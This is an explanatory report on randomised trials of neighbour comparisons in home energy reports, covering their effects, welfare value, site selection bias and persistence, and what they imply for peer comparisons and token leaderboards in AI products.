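# Neighbour comparisons on energy bills and peer comparisons in AI assistants: what the trials found and what they predict

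## What a peer comparison is and who now shows one

A peer comparison is a message that compares a person's behaviour with that of a group of similar people, called the reference group. Examples include a letter showing that a household used more electricity than similar homes nearby, and a note in a running app that ranks someone's monthly distance among runners of the same age.

The best-studied peer comparison is the home energy report, a regular letter or email from a utility that compares a household's energy use with that of similar homes and gives tips for using less. American utilities began sending these reports in about 2008. They often chose recipients by lottery, which gave economists some of the largest randomised trials in behavioural science. Makers of AI products have since begun to show users similar comparisons, such as percentiles, team benchmarks, leaderboards, or a chatbot's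 remark that most people do something. People who design or judge these displays can learn a good deal from the energy trials, but those trials tested a particular kind of letter, so their results may not carry over directly.

### What a home energy report contains

Utilities send the reports monthly, every two months or quarterly, separately from the bill, according to *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (Sussman, Johnson and Bradley-Wright, 2026). Opower, the best-known supplier of the reports, and other firms in the business helped pay for that review. Utilities enrol customers automatically, and usually 2 percent or fewer opt out.

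The report centres on a chart, which has three horizontal bars in the standard layout that Opower's owner, Oracle (2026), describes in a configuration guide for utilities. For a household that used 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity last month, the "You" bar would show 900, and the "Similar Homes" bar might show 780. The "Efficient Homes" bar, which represents the 20% of similar homes that used the least, might show 500. A sample explanation from Oracle defines the similar homes as 100 houses within four miles that have the same heating fuel and about the same floor area. Some utilities call them "neighbours".

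A rating below the chart shows whether the household is doing "great" or "good", or is using more than average. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) describes an early version in which smiley faces accompanied the two favourable ratings. The supplier follows the rating with tips on habits and purchases, chosen to suit the household. For example, a home that used a lot of power the previous summer was more likely to get a suggestion to buy an efficient air conditioner.

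Some reports use a different design. Lindquist (2020), writing for Oracle in *Revamped home energy report shows what really motivates us to cut energy*, explained that some customers found the comparison embarrassing or offensive. Opower's designers therefore drew up an alternative, with a green "efficiency zone" for the household to get into and a gauge running from fair to great. Oracle still recommends the three bars to utilities whose main aim is saving energy, so it seems to accept that a gentler comparison saves less.

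All of these figures are old by the time anyone reads them. In the Minnesota programme that Allcott studied, about three weeks passed between the meter reading and the letter. An AI product can refresh its comparison every time the user opens it.

### From a doorhanger to Opower

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers hung messages on people's doors giving the household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and a few suggestions for saving. Half the households also got a hand-drawn happy or sad face. The comparison led heavy users to use less electricity and light users to use more, but the happy face prevented the light users' increase. In a 2018 retrospective with the same title, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues recalled that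 the local utility had refused to share its records, so the team read the meters itself.

Two Harvard graduates, Dan Yates and Alex Laskey, were looking for a business that would help address climate change. In Harvard Magazine's *Opower's Alex Laskey and Daniel Yates want to transform the electric industry*, they describe coming across research on Californian energy use by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the San Marcos team. In 2007 they founded a company, first called Positive Energy and later Opower, which made Cialdini its chief scientist.

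The published versions of this story differ slightly. In a TED talk transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Laskey credits a different doorhanger test, in which students tried several appeals to save energy and only the one about the neighbours worked. Scientific American's *Finding the "Weapons" of Persuasion to Save Energy* says the company commissioned that test. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own account, in which the test was part of a grant they had nearly finished before they turned to San Marcos. Both experiments came out of the same research programme and contributed to the reports.

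The business grew quickly, and in 2012 its reports went to 6.2 million households through 85 utilities, according to *Opower*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Oracle agreed to buy the company for about $532 million (Oracle, 2016). In an April 2026 press release, Oracle put enrolment at 44.6 million households, but that figure covers every Opower programme, including bill alerts and online tools as well as the reports. Sussman and colleagues give firmer evidence of the reports' reach, noting that roughly two thirds of the 53 biggest American energy utilities ran report programmes between 2021 and 2023.

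### What people do and what people approve of

The San Marcos team added the faces because of a distinction that Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) had drawn in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, or are believed to do. An injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict in the same place. Litter all over a car park floor is evidence of a descriptive norm of littering, while a passer-by's disapproving look at someone who drops a wrapper expresses an injunctive norm against it.

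Cialdini and colleagues tested the theory in a hospital car park. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of 139 visitors and watched whether each driver threw theirs on the ground. There were no bins nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish beforehand. An accomplice walked past each visitor and, in half the cases, dropped a handbill. When the accomplice only walked past, 32 percent of drivers littered on the dirty floor and 14 percent on the clean one. When the accomplice dropped the handbill, 54 percent littered on the dirty floor and 6 percent on the clean one, though the fall from 14 to 6 percent was not statistically reliable by itself. Simple imitation cannot explain these results, because imitators would litter more after seeing someone litter, whatever the state of the floor. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that a norm moves people mainly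 when something draws their attention to it, which is the "focus" in the theory's name.

By choosing what to display, the designer of a comparison therefore also chooses which norm the reader will have in mind. Bars on a chart draw attention to what other people do, and the word "great" or a smiley face adds what other people think of that behaviour.

### Information or pressure

Why should a household care what the neighbours use? Opower's own people gave different answers. In The Takeaway's *Neighborhood energy conservation* (2013), a radio item about the company's work in Sacramento, Cialdini insisted: "It's not peer pressure, it's peer proof." On his view the neighbours' behaviour is simply evidence about what is sensible. Laskey, in the TED talk, drew nearly the opposite moral: "social pressure, that's powerful stuff". (Neither man was a disinterested witness. Laskey ran the company,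 and the business site Trellis listed Cialdini among its investors.)

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished the two answers in 1955, long before Opower, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means accepting what others do or say as evidence about reality, while normative influence means going along with what others expect.

According to the information account, most households have only a vague idea of how much electricity they use or why. A family that learns that comparable homes use far less may infer, as Allcott puts it, that it has missed cheap ways to save. According to the conformity account, the family already knows it could turn off the lights, and the chart makes it uncomfortable about using more than similar homes.

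Deutsch and Gerard's experiment gives some idea of how the second force works. Belonging to a team with a shared stake affected students' answers more than visibility did. The students judged the lengths of lines after other supposed students had unanimously given wrong answers, either aloud or by signal. Over two rounds of eighteen judgments, students who answered aloud and face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group, while those who answered by pressing a button behind a partition made 5.92. When the researchers kept the partitions but told students that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47.

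A home energy report is private, like the answers that participants gave by pressing a button behind a partition in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. The neighbours never see the report and do not know that they are part of the comparison. Any pressure must come largely from the household's expectations of itself, which Deutsch and Gerard counted as a form of normative influence. With a leaderboard that a whole office can see, or a benchmark for a team with a common target, pressure can also come from colleagues.

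Allcott adds a motive that doesn't fit neatly into either account. People may be more willing to contribute to a common good, such as a stable climate, once they learn that others are contributing. A person's daily use of a chatbot doesn't obviously serve any common good, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the energy results to AI assistants.

If comparisons work by informing people, the figure has to be true and the reference group relevant, and a person who already knows the figure should hardly react. If they work by pressure, even an inaccurate figure could change people's behaviour, and the designer has more responsibility.

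### What a randomised trial can show

A household's electricity use can fall after it receives a comparison for reasons that have nothing to do with the comparison. A mild summer cuts everyone's use, and a household with an unusually high bill will tend to have a lower one the next month even without a letter. A randomised trial accounts for both by choosing at random which households get reports and comparing them with the rest. Allcott's trial at Connexus Energy, a Minnesota utility, randomly assigned 39,217 of 78,492 eligible households to get reports and the rest to get none. The two groups therefore had, on average, the same weather, kinds of house and attitudes to thrift, so any later difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the reports.

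That gap is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to get the message and people assigned not to. At Connexus it was a cut of 1.9 to 2.0 percent. In J-PAL's summary of twelve such trials, covering nearly 600,000 households, the cut was 2.0 percent, or 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day. The estimate includes households that threw the letter away unread, as it should, because a utility deciding whether to send the letters would have to pay for those too.

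An average effect can be small because everyone changed a little, or because some people changed a lot while others went the opposite way. A trial also measures the combined effect of everything the treated group received. Every treated household in Minnesota got the chart, the record of past use and the tips together, so Allcott could not tell which of them caused the effect. He noted that the popular press had credited the neighbour comparison in particular, and that nothing in the trial showed this to be true. Someone who cites the energy trials in support of a bare percentile in an AI product is making the same mistake.

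### Measured and asserted displays

A peer display is a peer comparison that an AI product shows, whether as a chart, a rank or a sentence in a chat. Peer displays come in two kinds, which differ in the source of the figure.

In a measured display, the company uses its usage records to count something its users did, defines a reference group and computes the figure. Microsoft's Copilot Benchmarks lets an organisation compare its staff's use of the Copilot assistant with that of other groups. OpenAI's yearly ChatGPT recap has shown users figures on their activity that year, including how it ranks. Some employers rank staff on leaderboards by tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. Home energy reports are also measured displays, since every bar is based on a meter reading.

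An asserted display is a statement in a chatbot's reply about what other people do. For example, someone asks how long to wait before following up on a job application, and the reply includes the claim that most applicants wait about a week. Unless the product has looked the figure up, it isn't based on a count of applicants. A language model generates replies from patterns it learned in training, so it can produce a fluent claim about "most people" even if nobody has surveyed them.

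The wording of a comparison doesn't reliably show whether it was measured. The doorhanger in Laskey's story was only a sentence saying that 77 percent of the neighbours had turned off their air conditioning and used fans, but it was based on a survey. A percentile that a chatbot quotes in conversation is also measured if the chatbot has just fetched it from the company's records. The useful check is whether someone at the company could produce the list of people and the calculation.

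The two kinds also cover different subjects. Measured displays are mostly about use of the product itself, because a company can measure only what it records. A chatbot can remark on other people's drinking, savings or marriages, and the user may never think of the remark as a comparison.

### The decisions in order

A person designing a peer display, or judging one already in use, has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

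1. Which way should the behaviour move? For electricity the answer was nearly always "down". For use of an AI assistant it may be up, down or neither.
2. How large a change would be worth having, and how long must it last?
3. Which users are likely to move the wrong way, and how many of them are there?
4. Who belongs in the reference group, and should the display show its average, its best performers or a rank?
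5. Should anything accompany the figure, such as a word of approval, a piece of advice or the chance to ask about it?
6. If an AI assistant delivers the comparison, what will users take it to know, and does it know that?
7. What test would reveal a harmful effect before release, and who will keep checking afterwards?

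## Deciding which way behaviour should move

Before choosing a chart, someone has to decide whether more or less of the behaviour would be an improvement. For home energy reports the answer looks easy. A household that uses less gas or electricity gets a smaller bill, and burning less fuel reduces pollution, which does harm that energy prices usually don't reflect. American regulators therefore tend to judge a report programme by comparing the value of the energy saved (about 2 percent of electricity use, on average) with what the utility spent.

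That sum leaves out the effects on the people who receive the letters. Some pay for insulation or turn down the thermostat and sit in a cooler room, and some find the chart unpleasant to read. If these burdens were large enough, the reports could cut energy use and still leave people worse off.

### What the reports are worth to the people who get them

Economists call measures like these nudges because they change behaviour without changing prices or removing options. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tried to measure the value of the reports, including the costs to recipients. They worked with Central Hudson Gas and Electric, a utility in New York State. Opower randomly chose half of 19,929 households to receive up to four reports on their gas use over the winter of 2014–15, and sent a one-page survey with the last report.

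Allcott and Kessler (2016) reproduce that survey in the working-paper version of the study. It asked households to make seven choices between money and another winter of reports. One offered a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque plus four more reports, and anyone who took the smaller cheque valued the reports at a dollar or more. Other questions let people who disliked the reports give up money to avoid them, for example by choosing a $9 cheque over a $10 cheque plus reports. The utility then drew one question by lottery and sent each household what it had chosen for that question, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

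Households valued a second year of reports at about $2.80 on average, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary of the published results. One in five would have paid at least $9, but 34 percent preferred to get no more reports even if they were free. Most of this 34 percent did not feel strongly, since 56 percent of them were within a dollar of indifference. The other 44 percent, about 15 percent of all respondents, would have given up a dollar or more to stop the reports.

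Very few of them had opted out. Of roughly 10,000 households that got reports, only sixteen had done so by September 2015. A low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that people like a comparison, and the same is true when a product team points to how few users have switched a display off.

A letter that anyone can throw away can still leave its reader worse off. Allcott and Kessler compare several ways a report could produce the same cut in gas use. Suppose it corrects a mistake by showing a family that heating the spare room costs more than they thought. The family gains, because the warmth they give up was not worth its price. Now suppose they already knew the price, and the chart only makes them feel guilty about every unit they burn. The guilt works like a tax, except that it raises no money for anyone. The family uses less gas than they would like and feels bad about the rest. Pride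 in each unit saved, by contrast, would leave them better off. The meter reading is the same in every case, so researchers who measure only energy use in a trial cannot tell a helpful report from a harmful one.

The survey answers suggest that several of these things were happening at once. Households whose survey included an extra sentence reminding them that the reports compared them with their neighbours valued the reports 69 cents less than other households did. A gap that large would turn up about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence made no difference, so this is suggestive at best. Heavier users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty. Yet 49 percent of people who answered by phone would have liked the reports less without the neighbour comparison, against 11 percent who would have liked them more, and 73 percent agreed that the information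 was useful.

### The net gain

The 2016 version sets out the welfare calculation per household for the second winter. Recipients valued the reports at $2.81, and the reduction in pollution was worth $2.70. The costs were $2.80 in lost revenue, which the utility would have to recover later through higher prices, and $2.22 to run the programme.

$2.81 + $2.70 − $2.80 − $2.22 = $0.49

The published version revised the estimates, and J-PAL gives the final gain as 77 cents per household. Ignoring the money and time people spent saving energy, the comfort they lost and the worry they felt would have overstated the gain almost fourfold. J-PAL notes that the overstatement could come to $620 million across all the report programmes running by January 2017.

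In the sum, the utility's lost margin and the reduction in pollution nearly cancel, which weakens the environmental argument. Central Hudson charged about 80 cents for gas that it bought for 37 cents, and the difference helped pay for pipes, billing and other fixed costs. Allcott and Kessler put the cost of the pollution from that much gas at 41 cents. Customers were therefore already paying slightly more than the full cost of their gas to society, including pollution. In this programme, the case for using less rested almost entirely on the benefit to households.

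The 49-cent gain depends on a carbon price of $40 a tonne, and a higher price would revive the environmental case. The gain would have disappeared if pollution damage had been 18 percent lower. Only about a quarter of households answered either survey. If all the others valued the reports at nothing, the programme lost $1.73 per household. Allcott and Kessler think that assumption is far too harsh, because people who answered only after repeated phone calls valued the reports about as highly as those who answered early. Their method also assumes that people who have received the reports for a year know what another year is worth to them, which seems reasonable for a letter about gas.

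So "less is better" holds in this case, though narrowly, and with large differences between households. About 60 percent of recipients valued the reports at less than they cost society. Allcott and Kessler estimate that choosing recipients by predicted benefit would double the gain. When Opower instead let customers choose, offering free reports to 250,000 customers of an Ohio utility, only 1.5 percent signed up.

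### When the average improves and people lose

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) show in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that whether a nudge helps depends on who changes their behaviour, as well as on whether the average moves the right way. Their example is sugary drinks, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of all customers never think about their health and have four drinks a week more than is good for them, while the other half think about it a great deal and already drink a sensible amount. If a warning label is added, the first group ignores it, while the second takes fright and cuts out two drinks a week. Average consumption falls by one drink, as the health department hoped, but the whole reduction comes from people who had no reason to cut back.

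In two online experiments, people chose between leasing a 23-mile-per-gallon car and a 30-mile-per-gallon car, or between sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives. The researchers estimated how mistaken each person's choices were, then showed most of them fuel-economy or health labels. Every label reduced average demand for the less efficient car or the sugary drink. But the effect of the fuel labels had no clear relation to how mistaken a person had been, and the drink labels had the most effect on the people who were least mistaken. With no tax in place, the best estimates were that the drink labels slightly increased welfare and the fuel labels slightly reduced it. Where a well-chosen tax already existed, both reduced welfare. Graphic health warnings cut demand more than enlarged nutrition labels did, but had a worse effect on welfare.

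The car choices were hypothetical and neither experiment included a peer comparison, so the estimates do not transfer to a peer display, but the reasoning does. If average use rises after an AI company introduces a ranking, the company cannot tell from the increase whether the extra use came from people who were using the product too little.

A public ranking also creates winners and losers through the recognition itself. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2019) found that public recognition motivated people in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, but that high performers gained a good deal from it and low performers lost a good deal. A later *Replication Report* reproduced the results of another experiment from the same project, in which participants did a real task for recognition. Home energy reports are private, so the energy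 trials provide little evidence about this harm to low performers, but the first AI leaderboards were visible to everyone.

### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early 2026 several technology companies were ranking staff by how many tokens they used. People called chasing a high count "tokenmaxxing". *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that executives were promoting heavy use as a sign of a high-performing employee. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that process the tokens, said that "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong."

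The best-known ranking was at Meta. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, quotes the original report by the news site The Information. An employee used company data to set up the ranking on Meta's intranet, where it was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's assistant Claude. It counted the tokens used by more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250, who could earn titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days staff used 60.2 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. Gergely calculated that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and guessed that Meta, with its discounts, might still have paid more than $100 million.

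Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues were running AI agents, programs that work through a task by themselves, for little or no purpose. They said those at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and one blamed some service outages on carelessly generated code. A day after The Information published the figures, Gergely confirmed that Meta had taken the ranking down.

Amazon's leaderboard ended much the same way. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon staff were giving the company's AI tool trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching the numbers anyway. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026)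 reports that an employee had created this leaderboard too, called KiroRank, and that Amazon discontinued it in May. A spokesperson said the company had never meant it to encourage "the use of AI for usage's sake".

People also inflated their AI use where there was no prize for using the most. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely they had asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and prototyped features only to throw them away, because they feared seeming to use too little AI. At Salesforce, staff could look up any colleague's spending. An engineer there said many did so to find the average and then spent slightly more.

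All of this comes from reporting, not trials. No company withheld its leaderboard from a random half of its staff, so nobody knows how much of the use would have happened anyway, or what share of it was pointless. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of employees. Much of the coverage also repeats The Information, the Financial Times, Business Insider or Gergely's interviews, so there are fewer independent accounts than its volume suggests. Still, a Microsoft engineer's description of padding the count is good evidence that padding was possible and that at least one person did it.

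The accounts differ on what these rankings were for. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending as good for productivity. In Roytburg's account, he said that his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. But this is only one engineer, who may well have been the best before using so many tokens. A long-serving Meta engineer suggested to Gergely that the real goal was more AI use, because records of it could help train Meta's next coding model. This was speculation, but if true, the pointless tasks were only partly a waste. Employees built both rankings, so perhaps nobody in charge ever had to say which result the company wanted.

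*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an October memo to software engineers from Terk Terkowitz, an Amazon vice president. Terkowitz called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity and warned against making them targets. He wrote that if engineers' work gains nothing from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing."

Terkowitz still thought that the usage numbers "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He encouraged managers to look at the people in the 10th and 90th percentiles of use on their teams, find out why the low users use so little, and check whether the high users' output has risen to match. Managers would be using the percentile to prompt questions rather than to grade staff, but staff who know that their manager is looking may still treat it as a grade.

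### The case for ranking people anyway

*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written on behalf of DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams work, gives a more serious defence of the leaderboards than Huang's. About 30 percent of the developers DORA surveyed trusted AI output only a little or not at all. People who never try a tool cannot learn where it helps, and a ranking is a fairly low-stakes way to get them started. It can also help identify heavy users whose methods are worth teaching to others. Gil Luria, an analyst who told Roytburg that the Amazon reports didn't "sound very healthy", accepted part of this argument, saying that most people will not try something new without an incentive.

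Conaway nevertheless concludes that the harms are larger. Staff can easily inflate the count, those who fear for their jobs feel pressure to do so, and some keep their best prompts from colleagues who have become rivals. This judgement carries some weight because DORA has studied software teams for over a decade, but part of the evidence again comes from Gergely's newsletter. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit, namely whether sceptical developers tried the tools because of a leaderboard and kept using them after it disappeared.

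Shopify's experience suggests the benefit may be real but short-lived. Its engineering chief, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company started a token leaderboard in 2025 to celebrate heavy users, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that staff would stop competing for the top. Thawar asks the biggest spenders what they are building, and an automatic cut-off stops sudden spikes in spending. Gergely credits the early version with getting developers to experiment. By 2026 the tools were better and fewer people needed the push, so the same display had less benefit and could lead to more waste.

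### A test for the outcome

Anyone designing a peer display should be able to name the outcome they want and explain why, and for whom, more or less of it is better. They should then check whether the displayed number can move in the approved direction without the outcome improving.

Home energy reports use a fairly good measure. They encourage a cheaper and less polluting way to heat a home, and the household gets most of the benefit. The usage figure comes from a meter. A family could shrink its gas bar by switching to electric heaters, but it would then pay for the electricity on another bill. An engineer compared with peers on token use can double the count by leaving an agent running overnight, and the employer pays. Goodhart's law, which Roytburg cites, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. How quickly that happens depends a great deal on how easy the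 number is to fake and who pays for faking it.

People can still game a measure of a better outcome. Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, thinks companies should rank engineers by output instead of tokens (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). But software companies have measured output in lines of code before, and Gergely recalls how easily programmers inflated the count. Conaway prefers measures such as the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that needs rework. A team could lower its cost per change by splitting its work into tiny changes, but it would be harder to improve both measures at once without doing better work. This is a reason to choose two measures that people would have to game in different ways.

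Designers are most likely to skip asking whom a change in behaviour would benefit. Higher token use may be good for the company that sells the tokens, bad for the employer who buys them, and good or bad for the employee, depending on how the manager interprets the figure.

For a consumer product, there may be no single direction in which use should move. Someone whose yearly recap puts them in the top 5 percent of chatbot users might be a translator who saves hours a day or a student who has stopped writing essays, and neither more nor less use would be better for both. Allcott and Kessler could at least ask each household what the reports were worth to it. A company that has not asked its users, and cannot say what they should want more of, has no grounds for labelling either high or low use "great".

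## How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Home energy reports usually cut a household's energy use by a little over 1 percent, according to later and much larger evidence than Opower's early trials. Those trials averaged 2 percent, which is still the best-known figure and was a fair estimate for the homes in them. The reasons for the difference matter to anyone who plans to forecast from a pilot.

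### What a 2 percent saving amounts to

Allcott analysed the early trials in 2011. According to J-PAL, the reports cut electricity use at all twelve utilities, by 1.4 to 3.3 percent depending on the utility. In a separate evaluation of two of Opower's first programmes, Ayres, Raseman and Shih found savings of 1.2 percent at Puget Sound Energy and 2.1 percent in Sacramento.

The average saving is 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what a home would save by leaving an old 60-watt bulb off for ten hours. That comes to about 226 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $23 at the ten cents a kilowatt-hour used in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014). Few families would notice a saving that small. But if a utility sent reports to 100,000 such homes, they would save 22.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 2,000 of those homes use in a year,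 and about $2.3 million. Allcott and Rogers put the cost of producing and posting a report at $1, so sending every home twelve a year would cost $1.2 million.

Allcott also estimated that electricity prices would have to rise by 11 to 20 percent to have the same short-run effect. The equivalent price rise is large, even though the letters change behaviour only slightly, because people respond little to electricity prices. The comparison implies that a 1 percent rise in price cuts use by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

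### Why the early trials promised too much

By February 2013 Opower had started 111 randomised trials with 58 American utilities, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the country. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used them to check whether the first trials accurately predicted the results of the later ones.

He used the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, as the evidence a planner would have had. The reports cut electricity use there by an average of 1.7 percent in the first year. (Savings grow over the first two years, which may be why this is below the 2.0 percent in his earlier study.) He then used two standard methods to adjust for known differences between these households and those at the 101 later sites, such as house size and electric heating. The resulting forecasts for the later sites were about 1.7 and 1.9 percent, but the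 actual average was 1.26 percent.

Actual savings fell short of those forecasts by a quarter to a third. In a programme covering all the country's large electric utilities, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. Adjusting for electric heating made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating save more than others, and they were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the predicted saving there.

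Allcott calls the problem site selection bias. It arises when the places that adopt or test a programme differ from the places where it might be used next in ways that affect how well it works. Each trial correctly measured the effect on its own customers, but the first customers were not typical.

The early trials were untypical in several ways. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Those that agreed tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who also responded more to the reports. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the reports worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they pay less attention to what the utility sends them. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who have more to cut, and added other customers later. On average, each new group a utility added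 saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

Starting with the most promising sites was mostly sensible. A young company sells first to the customers most likely to want its product, and a utility with a limited budget does well to begin where the savings are largest. But this makes the results unreliable as a forecast for everybody else, and the bias is hard to correct afterwards. The characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in the effect between earlier and later sites, and Allcott warned that even 111 trials might not give an unbiased forecast for the whole country.

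The San Marcos doorhanger trial fits the same pattern. It took place in what Allcott describes as a wealthy suburb, and its effects were three to six times those of even the first ten Opower programmes.

A company that tests a peer display is likely to repeat the mistake, because it will usually start with a keen corporate customer or with people who have signed up for new features. Allcott recommends drawing the test group at random from everyone who might eventually get the programme. In his data, a modest number of randomly chosen sites predicted the overall average better than a larger number taken in the order they had joined. Opower could not easily have done this, since every utility had to agree first. A chatbot maker can switch a display on for any user, so it has less reason not to sample at random.

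### What the reports save now

The most recent survey of the evidence is by Sussman and colleagues, published in May 2026 for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a nonprofit that promotes energy saving. The review's funders include Oracle (which owns Opower), two other suppliers (Uplight and Franklin Energy) and two utilities. Staff from Oracle and Uplight were among its outside reviewers. It recommends that regulators keep the programmes going, which is what its funders would want. Its figures are still useful because they come mostly from large randomised trials with outside evaluators.

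Sussman and colleagues draw on a 2016 ACEEE review, a 2022 meta-analysis by the consultancy Illume, and 13 newer evaluations. The meta-analysis pooled the results of 111 evaluations of programmes running between 2018 and 2022, a different set from Allcott's 111 trials.

| Evidence | What it covers | Electricity saving |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott, 2011 | Early Opower programmes | 2.0% on average |
| Allcott, 2015 | First ten sites, first year | 1.7% on average |
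| Allcott, 2015 | Next 101 sites, first year | 1.26% on average |
| ACEEE review, 2016 | 31 programmes, up to 2015 | Median of about 1.6% |
| Illume meta-analysis, 2022 | 111 evaluations, 2018–2022 | 1.16% on average |
| Sussman and colleagues, 2026 | 13 newer evaluations | 0.31% to 2.29% |

The reports save less gas than electricity. Illume's average for gas was 0.87 percent.

Sussman and colleagues' own numbers cast doubt on their conclusion that the reports change behaviour at roughly the same rate as when utilities first sent them, since 1.16 percent is well below 1.6 percent, let alone 2.0. The numbers do not prove a decline either, because the rows of the table mix medians with means and first-year results with later ones. Part of the difference comes from timing, as Sussman and colleagues found that the weakest results among the newer evaluations came from programmes in their first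 year or two, before savings had built up. A modern programme is likely to save a little over 1 percent, and 2 percent would be a good result.

A pooled average can also mislead if studies with disappointing results are never published. This publication bias is a particular worry with small experiments on norm messages, where a null result may be less likely to be published than a large effect. Allcott's 111 trials are a useful check because Opower gave him first-year results for all the trials it had begun by February 2013, so he did not have to rely on published studies. The average saving was 1.31 percent, with a range of 0.5 to 2.6 percent. (The company's own analysts did the calculations, using procedures they had agreed with him.) No site came close to the savings of 5 to 20 percent reported in earlier reviews of feedback and similar energy experiments, many of them small, as Allcott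 noted in his Minnesota study.

When a sentence about other people changed behaviour by 10 percent or more in a published experiment, a designer has reason to ask how many similar experiments went unreported and how closely the participants resemble the product's users.

### What happens in the weeks after a letter

Most utilities in the early trials read their meters about once a month, which is too rarely to show how people react in the days after a letter arrives. Allcott and Rogers studied Opower's three longest-running programmes, with 234,000 households in all, and one of the three utilities had meters that recorded electricity use every day.

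At the utility with daily readings, the first reports arrived around 24 October 2008. By 3 November, the households that received them had cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1 to 1.3 percent, but their use then began to rise again. Over the first four letters, the saving typically peaked about ten days after a letter arrived. Households that got a letter only once a quarter lost about half of their initial saving within two months, then cut their use again when the next letter came. Allcott and Rogers call this cycle "action and backsliding". They estimate that the saving from each of the first four quarterly letters would have disappeared in just over three months without another letter.

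Allcott had already seen signs of the same cycle in Minnesota, where the quarterly group's saving shrank by almost half between letters.

From the fifth letter on, the sudden drop in energy use after each delivery was less than a fifth of its earlier size. But the total saving kept growing, and the rebound between letters became too small to measure reliably. Households were apparently settling at a lower level of use and no longer needed each new letter to prompt them to cut back.

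The early cycle suggests that the reports don't work only by informing people. A family that learns in October that it uses more electricity than it needs still knows this in December, so if information were enough, the family would cut back and keep its use down. Allcott and Rogers think the report works more as a reminder. For a week or two it makes turning off the lights feel worth the trouble, and then the family throws it away and stops thinking about it.

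It seems unlikely that households slip back because they try out the tips and drop the ones that don't save much. People began to slip back less than two weeks after the letter, usually before they could have seen from an electricity bill whether the tips were working. In surveys, too, recipients seemed to be putting more effort into things they already did, with little sign that they were trying new ones.

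Because of this cycle, a short test of a peer display will overstate the effect. A product team that measures use for two weeks after switching on a new percentile will be measuring the same period in which early home energy reports had their strongest immediate effect.

### What remains when the letters stop

After about two years, each of the three programmes stopped sending letters to around a third of its recipients, chosen at random, and kept writing to the rest. Because the choice was random, Allcott and Rogers could measure both how much of the effect from the first two years lasted after the letters stopped and how much further letters added.

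For two to three years after their letters stopped, households used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day less (about 2 percent) than homes that had never had a report. Their savings faded by 10 to 20 percent a year, four to eight times more slowly than between the first few letters. At that pace, the savings would take five to ten years to disappear. Households that kept getting letters saved 50 to 60 percent more than those that stopped, so the reports were still having an effect after two years.

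This mattered for budgets because utilities and regulators had commonly assumed that savings ended with the last report. Under that assumption, two years of reports would have saved each household $41 to $63 of electricity. Allcott and Rogers observed savings of $100 to $149 per household by the end of their data.

Two years of letters had a more lasting effect than one or two letters, perhaps because people bought equipment, such as an efficient fridge, that kept saving electricity without further effort, or formed habits, such as switching off the lights when they left a room. Allcott and Rogers could partly check the first explanation because the utilities recorded which customers claimed rebates or loans for efficient appliances, insulation and heating systems. At one site, 48 of every 1,000 households that got reports joined one of these schemes, compared with 44 of every 1,000 households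 that did not get reports. The difference accounted for less than 2 percent of the electricity saved.

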